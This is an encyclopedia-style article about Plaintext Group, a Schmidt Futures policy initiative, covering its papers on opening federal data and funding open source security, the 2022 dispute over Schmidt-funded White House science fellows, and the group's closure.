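# Plaintext Group: Schmidt Futures' technology policy initiative and its proposals to the US government

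## What Plaintext Group was, who worked there and how it ended

Plaintext Group was a small technology policy initiative that wrote research papers and proposals for the US government in and around 2021. It was part of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation founded in 2017 by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. The group, which called itself nonpartisan, produced five policy papers, a searchable dataset of papers from artificial intelligence (AI) conferences, and a public call for ideas on how to sustain open source software, which is software whose licence lets anyone use, change and share its code.

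Schmidt Futures presented itself more as a talent scout than as a grant-maker with fixed causes. Its *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) describes its method as betting early on exceptional people, and sorts its programmes by whether those people join a network, work together on a hard problem, or build shared tools. Plaintext was in the hard-problem category, alongside a climate-modelling institute, a task force on synthetic biology and a commission on the future of New York that Eric Schmidt chaired.

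### Purpose and papers

Plaintext brought technologists and policy professionals together to turn complex technical concepts into "plain text" for policymakers, researchers, philanthropies and nonprofits. It also intended to produce its own research. Elizabeth Young McNally, then an executive vice president at Schmidt Futures, explained the rationale in the fact sheet. She said many problems in policy and geopolitics are fundamentally technical, so the people working on them should be strong technologists who have also learned how policy works.

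Schmidt Futures had earlier described the group, on its *Positive Social Uses of Technology* page, as "working to strengthen U.S. leadership" through technology and scientific discovery. That aim fits the group's proposals, which argued for open data partly on the ground that other countries were pulling ahead, and for open source funding on national security grounds.

Schmidt Futures lists five papers, without dates, on its later page about the group, *Plaintext Group*. Some can be dated approximately from their contents.

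- *Playbook For Opening Federal Government Data* (2021), by Lacey Strahm and Victoria Houed, is about getting federal agencies to publish more of the data they hold. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) posted it on 10 September 2021. The version on Plaintext's own site cites a COVID-19 death count as of 2 June, so the drafting probably goes back to early summer.
- *Securing Open Source Software at the Source*, by Ashwin Ramaswami, asks Congress to pay for security work on widely used open source code. It has no date, but Ramaswami cites an executive order of May 2021 and treats the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 as still to come. That puts it between May and December 2021.
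- *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research*, from about 2021, belongs to a "China Series" that the group drew from its conference dataset.
- *Unheralded AI Researchers*, also undated, uses the same dataset to pick out prolific researchers outside the most famous universities. The data stop at 2019, though the text mentions conference submissions in 2020.
- *A National AI for Good Initiative*, from about 2021, concerns the identification and development of datasets.

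Schmidt Futures lists AI research and development, semiconductor manufacturing and the modernisation of government as the group's research subjects. The five titles cover AI and government modernisation but not semiconductors, and Schmidt Futures does not say whether a paper on semiconductors was planned, abandoned or circulated privately.

Besides writing papers, Plaintext staff worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on a National Robotics Research Cloud, the project that Schmidt Futures featured in its 2022 fact sheet. Robotics labs are expensive, their set-ups differ, and the field had no dataset on the scale of those that had transformed machine learning for images and text. The plan was to install robots in standardised surroundings at university centres, so that researchers elsewhere could operate them remotely, compare methods on agreed benchmarks and pool the resulting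 data. Schmidt Futures says that the team helped to "seed a pilot effort". It also says that Plaintext is no longer "originating new awards", which suggests that the group could award money or at least influence where it went. None of these documents lists the amounts or recipients.

### The people

The papers list few people and give them modest titles. Ramaswami is listed as a researcher in the PDF of the open source paper. Strahm and Houed are listed on the web version of the data playbook with the group's name but no job titles. The group's papers also list Jonathan Mak, Nick Rose, research intern Jasmine Sun and fellow Deepesh Chaudhari. Anna Mitchell is listed under Schmidt Futures, not Plaintext. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Anna Mitchell*, she was a senior associate product manager at Schmidt Futures and had a computer science degree from Stanford. Schmidt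 Futures ran a two-year associate product manager programme that rotated recent graduates through public-interest technology jobs, some inside the organisation.

It is unclear who led the group. McNally spoke for it in the fact sheet, but her title there covers "Talent Ventures", a wider portfolio, and Schmidt Futures does not call her the group's head. In the acknowledgements of *Unheralded AI Researchers*, Plaintext Group thanks Tom Kalil, Kumar Garg, Chris Kirchhoff and Jordan Blashek, among others, for help in forming the thesis. This suggests senior interest but does not show who was in charge. The founding date is also unclear, but the group was at work by the summer of 2021, and in April 2022 Schmidt Futures still presented it to prospective partners as a current programme.

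Schmidt Futures' page on the group has no information about where the staff went next. It lists an email address in Ramaswami's name for questions, so he was evidently still the contact when someone rewrote the page in the past tense. Kalil left to found Renaissance Philanthropy in 2024, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people.

### How the work reached Washington

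The group aimed its proposals at specific offices and bills, including two White House offices and the annual US defence bill. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and has little statutory authority over federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets and issues guidance that binds them. Members of Congress often attach unrelated proposals to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress passes one every year.

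According to Strahm and Houed, OMB could order agencies to act but dealt mainly with the rest of government, while OSTP could not give orders but could more easily bring in technologists from outside. They therefore wanted one official with a post in both White House offices.

Plaintext Group timed its proposals to fit the government's schedule. Strahm and Houed wrote for an administration in its first year, which was still setting its management priorities and had not yet filled the post of US Chief Technology Officer. Ramaswami wrote for a Congress preparing the next defence bill and suggested adding his proposal as an amendment. The group also designed its website for busy staff, and the page for each of these two papers had a button that copied the executive summary to the reader's clipboard.

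One channel was the Day One Project, an FAS programme that publishes short science and technology proposals for the US government. It began in January 2020, a year before the next presidential term, to have detailed proposals ready for a new administration. The playbook follows the format of these memos. It states the problem, sets out a plan of action that assigns each step to a named office, and answers likely questions.

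When Strahm and Houed published through the Day One Project, they were using an outlet that their parent organisation, Schmidt Futures, had helped to create and pay for. Schmidt Futures "led" the effort to establish the project, according to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* cited in *Working the Refs*, a critical investigation published in December 2022 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. Kalil and Garg both spoke at the launch. This does not count against the proposal, but its appearance under the FAS name is not an independent endorsement.

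Strahm and Houed based their list of obstacles to open data on conversations with employees of federal agencies, whom they hoped to influence, but they don't name the agencies or give the number of conversations in their main text. Kalil, chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, had been deputy director for policy at the White House's OSTP, and Garg, a managing director, had been an assistant director there. Both endorsed the open source paper, as did seven others, including Amotz Maimon, who also worked for Schmidt Futures, and people from places such as Harvard Business School and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. All nine signed in a personal capacity, and according to a note, not every endorser agrees with every line.

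### The dispute over Eric Schmidt's influence

These connections became a public controversy in 2022, though not because of Plaintext. On 28 March, Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt had gained unusual influence over OSTP. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, more than a dozen of the office's employees had been associates of Schmidt, and his charitable arm had indirectly paid two of them. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, had seen serious ethical problems in the arrangements and later filed a whistleblower complaint.

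The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows certain nonprofits, universities and research centres to lend staff to federal agencies temporarily and keep paying them, but it does not allow companies to do so. Schmidt Futures is legally part of a limited liability company, Futures Action Network, so it could not sponsor anyone directly. Instead, it gave money to FAS, which placed and paid the fellows through the Day One Project.

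In December Thompson reported that the practice went well beyond OSTP and that Schmidt's money helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration. The Washington Times (2022) account of that story lists fellows at agencies including the departments of Energy, Education, Transportation and Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission. It also says that Schmidt Futures covers the salaries, which overstates the organization's role, since it was one of more than 20 funders of the Day One Project.

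Critics argue that Schmidt had a conflict of interest. Ben Winters, counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this case in *Playing Both Sides* (2022). Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that urged Congress to spend far more on AI, while holding stakes in companies that stood to gain, among them the defence contractor Rebellion Defense. The commission refused to open its meetings and records until a lawsuit by Winters' organisation forced it to. Winters argues that the result was a federal policy that put AI development ahead of protection from its harms. Given this history, paying the salaries of science officials looks like another way for an investor to influence policy he could profit from.

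Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows in government and also pointed to Day One proposals that resembled Schmidt's own ventures. One was for a government technology fund of $5 billion a year for ten years, modelled on In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Schmidt was then backing a private fund on the same model. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about salaries, because donors tend to support organisations that already agree with them, and similar views do not show that Schmidt dictated anything. The investigators often qualify their claims with "appears".

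Schmidt Futures responded to the first story on the day it came out. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) argues that OSTP has been short of money for decades and has long relied on outside help, as Congress intended. The 1976 law that created the office urges its director to use the services and personnel of private organisations as fully as possible. According to the statement, philanthropies had pooled money for government staffing for more than 25 years. It also says that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the FAS fund, had no say over appointments and had made no policy decisions through OSTP, and that the article offered no example to the contrary.

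Others supported parts of this defence. According to InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, FAS and Schmidt Futures both stressed that no single funder supplied more than 30 percent of the money. Defenders of OSTP told E&E News, for *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office*, that using outside fellows had been customary for some time. The staff list E&E News consulted had 140 people, including those on loan or with outside funding, and two salaries are a small part of that. The White House called any suggestion of undue influence false and pointed to its ethics rules. A spokesperson for Schmidt told Politico that Schmidt had met every disclosure requirement and that experts should be able to move between sectors for the public's benefit.

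The two sides agree on the basic flow of money, and much of their quarrel is about how to interpret it. On a few points the defence is weaker than it seems. Schmidt Futures could be "one of 20" funders, provide "no more than 30 percent" and still be the largest by a wide margin, since an equal share among 20 would be 5 percent. The claim that FAS stood as a neutral party between donor and appointee is also hard to reconcile with an internal email from August 2021, which Senator Charles Grassley quotes in a letter to OSTP (2023). An OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, so at least that official thought the donor was paying for a particular hire. Aidinoff was an FAS fellow for six weeks, until he became OSTP's acting chief of staff.

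However, the critics did not identify a decision that OSTP made because of Schmidt's money. Their stronger point, which holds without such an example, was that the public could not easily find out who was paying its officials or check whether anyone had managed the conflicts of interest. Grassley asked OSTP to provide those records by 24 January 2023, including the agreement behind each placement and all communications with Schmidt Futures.

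Winters, Grassley, Tech Transparency Project and The Washington Times do not name Plaintext. The closest any of them comes is Tech Transparency Project's remark that Schmidt Futures employees or fellows had written a number of Day One papers, which Schmidt-funded bodies then also posted on their own sites. The data playbook was published this way, though the investigators may not have had it in mind. Strahm and Houed also recommended that agencies bring in data engineers for temporary "tours of duty", a phrase that Schmidt Futures later used in defending the fellowships. But they did not propose that private donors pay for these tours, and nobody in these accounts alleges that a Plaintext author held a government post on Schmidt's money or that a Plaintext paper served one of his investments. The controversy is relevant to interpreting the group's access to Washington, but it is not evidence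 of misconduct by its staff.

### Closure

Plaintext Group's public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was archived on 28 and 29 November 2023, which means it can still be read but not changed. The group's GitHub page lists four repositories, including the one that had invited ideas for open source software, and still describes the initiative as "being developed by Schmidt Futures".

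Schmidt Futures is more definite on its own website, where it writes that Plaintext "was" a policy initiative and no longer accepts proposals. The description no longer includes the sentence about strengthening US leadership, but it keeps the purpose of translation and the three research subjects. Schmidt Futures gives neither a closing date nor a reason. The press coverage of 2022 came before the closure and a reorganisation of the Schmidts' giving came after it, but neither explains the closure.

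That reorganisation shifted attention to Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt launched in 2024 to fund research. It has since joined an international project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The announcement does not mention Plaintext.

Schmidt Futures' website is a poor guide to how much of the organisation survived. Its staff page, *A community of ingenuity*, was still online in November 2025 and listed none of Plaintext's authors by name. But several entries have a job title and no name, and the newest photographs date from July 2023, four months before the repositories closed.

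## Opening government data for research and AI

Two of Plaintext's five papers start from the premise that machine learning systems learn patterns from examples, so a good system for forecasting energy demand, for instance, needs good data on energy demand. For many public problems, such data is scattered, private or missing. The federal government holds a lot of it and could pay for more. *A National AI for Good Initiative* (Mitchell, Sun and colleagues, 2021) mainly called for the government to fund new datasets, while Strahm and Houed's data playbook called for it to release the ones it already had.

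### A budget for public datasets

Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2021 for the incoming Biden administration, and FAS posted it in February. They argue, partly on economic grounds, that large datasets are slow and expensive to build, and that companies that build them often have little reason to share them. If the government funds a dataset, it can also choose which problem the data addresses, and researchers will tend to work on problems that have data available. Traffic data is one example. Thousands of US jurisdictions and companies each hold part of it, and combining it could help experts plan freight routes and cut emissions.

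Their main evidence that researchers follow data is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, which they say came out in 2007 as a competition. Work on ImageNet began around 2007, but its creators published it in 2009 and the annual competition started in 2010. The mistake does little harm to the argument. If anything, the correct dates help it, because companies are unlikely to give away a dataset that needs years of labelling before anyone can compete.

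The proposed initiative would support six kinds of activity:

- a prize competition for ideas about which datasets would be most valuable
- money to place researchers inside agencies that hold or fund a lot of data, such as the Veterans Health Administration
- an ombudsman to push for the release of data that the government owns or has paid for
- incentives for companies to share the cost of resources they all need
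- trials of techniques that protect privacy
- support for work on safety, bias and transparency, for instance by funding a dataset only if it is representative

The ombudsman proposal has the most concrete example. The Joint Pathology Center, part of the Department of Defense, owns tens of millions of slides and tissue samples, which Mitchell and colleagues thought would be invaluable to medical researchers if someone digitised, annotated and published them. An ombudsman could argue for this work but do little of it. Scanning requires equipment, annotation requires pathologists, and publication raises the question of what the patients agreed to. The paper gives no cost estimate.

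The model for competitions was SpaceNet, in which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and In-Q-Tel worked with companies including Maxar and Amazon Web Services. The partners released satellite images, set challenges such as identifying buildings in them, and made the winning models open source. Mitchell and colleagues say that SpaceNet attracted top researchers and that other fields could copy the design, citing SpaceNet's own website and a blog post on its fourth anniversary. SpaceNet was also a fairly easy case, because sharing satellite images doesn't require patients' consent, as sharing medical data can.

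The new National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, inside OSTP, would lead the work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, would provide at least $100 million a year from its existing AI research budget. Mitchell and colleagues put that budget for fiscal year 2021 at $868 million in one place and $850 million in another, so the initiative would take about 11.5 or 11.8 percent of it. NSF would have had to cut other AI research to make room, and the paper does not specify which. Fiscal year 2021 was also already three months old. OSTP, which has little authority over agencies, would have directed a programme that NSF paid for.

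The government does not appear to have set up the initiative in this form. It made more progress on computing power, which Mitchell and colleagues had treated as a supporting service. They expected researchers to use a proposed National Research Cloud, backed by 22 universities. That idea grew into the National AI Research Resource, which NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing, data and software. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reported on a new NSF centre to widen access to computing power and other resources, and NSF has also announced regional hubs for the same purpose.

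The closest match to the data proposal is $83 million in awards that NSF announced through its Integrated Data Systems and Services programme. That is the total for a set of awards, whereas Plaintext proposed at least $100 million every year. The money also goes to data infrastructure, the systems researchers use to access data. The 2021 proposal was instead to pick public problems and then build datasets for them, which is probably harder to fund because someone has to choose the problems.

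### The law on open data and the case for a playbook

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (the Evidence Act), requires each agency to keep a full inventory of its data and to make data open by default. The act defines an "open Government data asset" as one that the agency has released or could release, and that is machine-readable, available in a non-proprietary format, free of restrictions on reuse other than intellectual property rights, and based on an open standard. A plain spreadsheet file meets this definition, unlike a scanned table in a PDF.

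The act does not require agencies to release anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, nor does it create a central store of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) describes the government's data website as mostly a directory that collects descriptions of datasets and sends users to the agencies' own sites.

Strahm and Houed argued that agencies were far from complying. Their main figure is the 2,258 datasets that were still non-public at the end of 2020. They report that over half of agencies failed to publish documents about how they govern data, then attribute the 2,258 datasets to "the agencies that did post". But their footnotes take the two figures from different milestones in the government's data strategy, one about governance documents and one about inventories, so 2,258 is not the count for the agencies that published governance documents.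 They also give no total for comparison, and some datasets are non-public for good reason. They conclude that a "sizable amount" of data that agencies could legally share with trusted researchers remains inaccessible. That may well be true, but a count of non-public datasets cannot establish it.

The rest of the evidence comes from interviews. A footnote lists 18 agencies, "and more", including NASA, the IRS and the FBI, whose staff took part in a personal capacity. It does not give the number of people interviewed, their jobs or the questions they were asked, so readers cannot tell whether an obstacle came up in every interview or only once. OMB is not on the list, although most of the playbook's important requests depend on it.

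Strahm and Houed sort what they heard into nine obstacles, in no order of importance. Congress provides no dedicated money for agencies' chief data officers (budget), and data teams lack technical staff and training (workforce). OMB had not issued the instructions the law required (guidance), and agencies had little to gain by complying (incentives). Some of the data consists of photographed handwritten notes in desktop folders (quality), and much of it contains personal information (privacy). Agencies often decide that opening their data is not worth the cybersecurity risk (security). They may not know which outsiders could use their data (community), and they respond better when someone asks for a particular dataset for a particular purpose (specificity).

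Strahm and Houed wanted President Biden to make open data a Cross-Agency Priority Goal. The White House sets these goals for several agencies at once, as part of the President's Management Agenda, and reports on progress. In 2018, the Trump administration set one on using data as a strategic asset. The playbook proposed reviving that goal with more emphasis on openness. The deputy chief technology officer with the joint OMB and OSTP post would work only on open data.

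Many of the detailed remedies came from elsewhere. In their footnotes, Strahm and Houed attribute four to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt had chaired, and others to bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Collecting good ideas in one place is useful to a busy official, but because these were borrowed, the playbook was rarely the obvious source when the government later adopted one.

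### Guidance, staff and privacy

The law required agencies to build inventories and OMB to issue guidance on how to do so. Strahm and Houed give July 2019 as the deadline for that guidance. OMB missed it, and GAO warned that this could hold back agencies' progress. The playbook recommended that OMB issue the guidance and that Congress press it to do so through letters, hearings and language in must-pass bills.

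The Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), usually known as M-25-05, requires agencies to list every data asset they hold, including those they cannot release, in a standard format on their websites. Each agency must also publish an open data plan and let the public request priority for particular datasets. An agency may prioritize a dataset for any of ten reasons, including its use in developing or testing an AI system. The deadline for most of these requirements was 30 September 2026. The office had circulated a draft in September 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, but did not issue the final version until 15 January 2025, five and a half years late and five days before Biden left office.

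M-25-05 therefore resolves the guidance obstacle and part of the specificity obstacle. But OMB defines data assets more narrowly than the law does, counting only material with at least some structure, such as rows and columns. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies may leave out unstructured material, which would probably include the photographed notes in the playbook.

The government's personnel system had no job category for data scientists, so agencies hired them as statisticians or IT specialists. Strahm and Houed wanted the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to create a separate category, or occupational series. OPM did so three months later, on 20 December 2021, in its *Position Classification Flysheet and Qualifications Standard for the Data Science Series, 1560* (2021).

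The new series was already in development when the playbook asked for it. OPM had issued guidance on data scientist job titles in June 2019, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the series as more than two years in development. In its 2021 action plan, OMB expected the series by the end of that year, according to Federal News Network. *H.R. 3533* (2021), which the House of Representatives passed on 30 September, would also have ordered OPM to create or update such a series.

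Protecting privacy is more difficult. Strahm and Houed say that many agencies lack the expertise to protect personal information in the data they release. Removing names is often not enough, because a health file without names may still contain birth dates, sexes and postcodes, which anyone can try to match with a voter roll that lists the same details next to names. Officials call this the mosaic effect. An agency can compare a new file with everything already public, as M-25-05 requires for sensitive data, but it cannot compare it with data published later, and it cannot recall a file that people have already copied. Strahm and Houed mention this risk only in a footnote, although agencies' chief information officers had raised it in a 2017 report that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

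Mitchell and colleagues put more faith in technical protections. They suggest synthetic data, which imitates real records, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε gives strong privacy but noisy results. Differential privacy works well for totals over large populations and much less well for small groups, such as patients with a rare disease. It is not obvious how it would protect a published image of someone's tissue.

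The playbook's main proposal for protecting privacy was a National Secure Data Service, which would help researchers link and analyse sensitive data without making it public. Data restricted in this way would not meet Strahm and Houed's own definition of open data, which is data that is free to use, modify and share.

The idea dates from a 2017 recommendation by the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking, and a bill to create the service was before the House four months before the playbook came out. Congress authorised a five-year trial in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, runs the trial and has overseen nearly 40 projects to inform the service's design, according to its *Demonstration Projects*. The service was still a trial in 2026, but with a new purpose. NCSES's *Legislation and Alignment* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which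 calls for the trial to provide a secure computing environment and an online portal for AI work on restricted federal data. This is close to what both Plaintext papers proposed, at least for approved users.

None of these agencies credits Plaintext. OPM presents the job series as support for the Evidence Act, NCSES traces the data service to the 2017 commission, and OMB presents M-25-05 as the guidance that the law required.

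### Money and White House authority

Strahm and Houed concede that many open data laws are unfunded mandates, which give agencies work without money to do it. They suggest that Congress add funding to annual spending bills and that agencies apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for IT projects across government. They do not estimate how much agencies would need. Without that money, a priority goal would have added work for teams that were already overstretched.

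OMB responded in M-25-05 by letting agencies postpone converting a dataset when the cost would exceed the benefit. This is reasonable, but a reluctant agency could use it to avoid converting data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies do not have to document how they decide.

It is also doubtful that a White House appointee could have achieved much. OMB had clear legal authority and a deadline, yet it took six years after the act passed to issue a memorandum. That may be because nobody senior enough worked on open data full time, which would support the playbook. But a deputy chief technology officer would have depended on OMB's director for any real power and could not have hired data staff for the agencies. The post would probably have sped up the guidance more than the release of data.

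The administration took up neither of the two main requests, as far as the public record shows. Open data was not among the three priorities of its November 2021 management agenda, which were the federal workforce, public services, and the business side of government, such as procurement. There is no sign that anyone created the joint post. The Chief Data Officers Council, on which three of the playbook's remedies relied, lapsed in December 2024, and the White House revived it the following month, FedScoop reported.

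### Federal data in 2026

M-25-05 remained in effect after the change of administration, but agencies were not ready for its deadline. In FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026), the council's chair, Kirsten Dalboe, said that a complete inventory by 30 September would "probably be very difficult" and recommended a phased approach. The upheaval in the federal workforce under President Trump had also affected data teams.

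A month after the deadline, Hart, Stefanik and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, found that only six of 24 major agencies had a current open data plan. Twelve of the 72 posts for chief data officers, evaluation officers and statistical officials were vacant. These figures measure paperwork and staffing, and an agency could publish useful data without a current plan. Better measures are hard to find, partly because OMB had still not produced the compliance reports the law requires every two years, as the Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026.

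Meanwhile, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries in October 2026 for datasets, parts of datasets and tools that agencies had ended or removed since January 2025. One entry is for a twice-yearly report on petroleum storage capacity, which the Energy Information Administration last published in May 2024 and formally discontinued in February 2026. The playbook has no remedy for such losses, because its nine obstacles are all reasons why data is never released. The law does not require agencies to keep a dataset online once they have published it, and a 2017 bill that would have required notice before removal did not become law.

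FAS, which published both Plaintext papers, now hosts a Data Policy Institute that works on the problem. FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* (2026) describes how Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist, and her team there monitor what is happening to federal data.

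## Public money for the security of open source software

*Securing Open Source Software at the Source* (PDF dated 11 June 2021) dealt with code that agencies used every day but mostly did not own, whereas the data papers dealt with material that the government held or could pay for. In the paper, Ramaswami compared open source software to roads and bridges. Everyone relies on it, but its maintainers are often volunteers who lack the time or the wish to do security work. He wanted Congress to find out which code matters most and pay to secure it.

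### The evidence for a problem

Ramaswami cites a 2021 report by the software company Synopsys to show how much software depends on open source. More than 98 percent of the codebases Synopsys audited contained open source components, and open source made up 75 percent of their code, up from 36 percent in 2015. These codebases were not a random sample, but the result is so lopsided that a random one would probably not change it much.

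Ramaswami's best example of the danger is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, the volunteer-maintained library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. The flaw exposed about 500,000 sites. Ramaswami says OpenSSL handled secure communications for 17 percent of servers on the internet, but 17 percent was the share of encrypted sites that had the faulty feature switched on. OpenSSL was more widespread than that, so the error understates his case.

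Equifax is a weaker example, because more money for open source developers would not have helped. In 2017 the credit reporting company announced that hackers had taken the personal information of 147 million people, and the settlement came to $425 million. US prosecutors later identified the hackers as members of China's army. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open source framework for web applications. The Struts developers had released a fix about two months before the break-in, but Equifax had not installed it.

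In a 2020 survey of open source contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, unpaid maintainers especially wanted outsiders to contribute security fixes, which was among the work outsiders least wanted to do. The maintainers preferred to spend their own time on new features, and described security in terms such as "soul-withering chore". In a separate 2018 survey, 44 percent of maintainers said they had never done a security audit. These findings suggest that general donations might not improve security much, and the researchers who ran the 2020 survey thought money would work best if donors earmarked it for specific purposes.

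None of this shows that open source is less safe than other software. Ramaswami himself says that only two of the ten flaws attackers most routinely exploited as of 2020 involved open source, and the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks, which he also mentions, went through commercial products. Neaher (2025), in *Securing the Open Frontier*, judges the two kinds of software about equally secure. The case for public money is about who pays for repairs. A company can charge its customers for them, but a volunteer whose library is inside thousands of products usually can't, and each user has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

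### How the centre would have worked

Ramaswami acknowledges in his executive summary that he took the basic idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress had created to propose a national cybersecurity strategy. In its March 2020 report, the commission recommended a set of Critical Technology Security Centers, including one for open source (recommendation 4.1.1). Ramaswami's additions were mostly details about what such a centre would do.

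To start, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would identify the open source components that matter most to critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for judging how critical and how vulnerable each component is. These guidelines would resemble the existing system that scores software flaws for severity. The results would go into a public catalogue that the government kept up to date.

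Congress would then pay for two kinds of work:

- An emergency fund would cover short, narrow security jobs, such as fixing a critical flaw, hardening a particular program, or running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws.
- A wider fund would cover training, events and research, for instance on how developers choose the libraries their own code relies on.

The agency in charge would publish its criteria for awards, and applicants would have to show that they met them. Ramaswami gives no budget. The Django Fellowship, his model for the emergency grants, is an odd fit because it pays developers to handle a web framework's bugs and security releases continuously, which is closer to routine maintenance than to emergency work.

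He lists possible criteria without saying how to combine them, which matters more than it might seem. Take an invented library, "datefix", that converts dates from one format to another. One person maintains it in the evenings. Few people download it, but a supplier copied it years ago into billing software that many water companies use. Compare it with a popular web framework that has a dozen full-time developers, and give each a made-up score from 0 to 10:

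| Criterion | datefix | Web framework |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of users | 1 | 10 |
| Complexity of the code | 2 | 9 |
| Shortage of full-time developers | 10 | 1 |
| Use by government agencies | 0 | 8 |
| Use in infrastructure | 9 | 5 |
| Downloads | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | **23** | **43** |

If the centre adds up the scores, the framework ranks far above datefix. But Ramaswami wanted to fund components that are both critical and in need of support, which is closer to multiplying the scores than adding them. If the centre multiplies each project's highest score for use by its score for the shortage of developers, datefix gets 9 × 10 = 90 and the framework gets 10 × 1 = 10. Another of his criteria, how often a package is updated, is ambiguous, because if datefix has not changed in three years, its maintainer may have either abandoned it or finished it.

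Data on downloads and dependencies are hard to get. Open Source Collective's *Identify, Secure, and Sustain Critical, Open Source Components* (2022) quotes an industry plan, according to which software distribution channels often treat such data as a proprietary advantage. A public catalogue of important but neglected code could also help attackers choose targets, a risk Ramaswami does not discuss.

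He left open where the centre should go. The Homeland Security science directorate had a research agency that already made grants, and it had run an earlier programme to promote open source. CISA's mission fitted better, and it had recently invested in Arlo, an open source tool for auditing elections. The directorate seems better suited to managing the funds, and CISA to managing the catalogue. Either way, his proposed amendment to the fiscal 2022 NDAA would write both tasks into law.

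The paper's best precedent is the European Commission's FOSSA programmes, which paid for an inventory of critical open source software and a bug bounty that led to fixes for dozens of serious flaws. The claim of a 200 percent return on GeoNode, an open source mapping project, is less persuasive because the estimate comes from the World Bank facility that invested in it. Ramaswami says his recommendations have "broad support across the aisle". Besides the Solarium report, he cites a Brookings article by Frank Nagle and an Atlantic Council report by Trey Herr and colleagues. Nagle and Herr both endorsed his paper, so this is not much evidence of support beyond his own circle.

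### The Virtual Incubator

Plaintext also tried to fund open source work itself. In December 2021, it opened its public call for ideas, the Open Source Software Virtual Incubator, which covered research, technical work, new institutions and policy. That same month, organisations around the world rushed to patch a severe flaw in the logging tool Log4j.

Plaintext Group's *Open Source Software Virtual Incubator*, the repository for the project, describes a process in which applicants could post proposals on GitHub for anyone to comment on. Staff would respond with questions within a week, add the revised proposal to the public collection and open a discussion. Within a few weeks they would tell the applicant privately what support they could offer. *Possible grant for OSS work from Schmidt Futures*, a notice on a forum about sustaining open source, mentions small grants of up to $10,000 and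 larger ones of $100,000 or more.

Chaudhari (2022) advertised the call on a security mailing list on 10 March 2022, in *Grant Opportunities to Protect Open Source*, and linked to a Wall Street Journal article, "Protect Open-Source Software". Eric Schmidt and Frank Long wrote the article, with a contribution from Ramaswami, and it appeared online on 27 January. The article describes Long as Plaintext's founding research lead, which makes him the most likely person to have run the group's research.

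Schmidt and Long argue that the Log4j crisis was fundamentally a funding problem. They compare security work to preventive medicine, which costs less than treatment, and suggest that even a small part of the $9.8 billion the administration had requested for civilian cybersecurity would make a large difference. They ask Congress for a centre with the two tasks described in Ramaswami's paper, and suggest open source offices across federal agencies. They also call the problem a tragedy of the commons, which isn't quite right because code doesn't wear out with use, although the maintainers' time is limited.

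Plaintext gave money to at least one project. On 1 June 2022 Open Source Collective, a nonprofit that handles money and legal matters for open source projects, announced Ecosyste.ms, which Plaintext supported financially. Ecosyste.ms provides an open dataset and tools for mapping which software depends on which. The announcement does not mention the incubator, so the grant may have been separate, although the incubator's list of sample ideas included mapping dependencies.

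The size of the grant is unknown. Ecosyste.ms's public accounts on Open Collective list $28,400 from Open Source Collective since March 2022, and no contribution in the name of Plaintext or Schmidt Futures. Plaintext's money may have come through Open Source Collective, or it may never have passed through these accounts.

Ecosyste.ms is the closest match to Ramaswami's catalogue among the projects Plaintext demonstrably helped create. Open Collective's *Ecosystem Funds is Generally Available* describes a scheme that uses Ecosyste.ms data to pass company donations on to critical projects. The scheme started with $67,500 from the software company Sentry and paid out more than 80 percent of its funds to 136 projects. If Sentry's donation was its only funding, each project received around $400 or $500 on average, which is far too little for a security audit.

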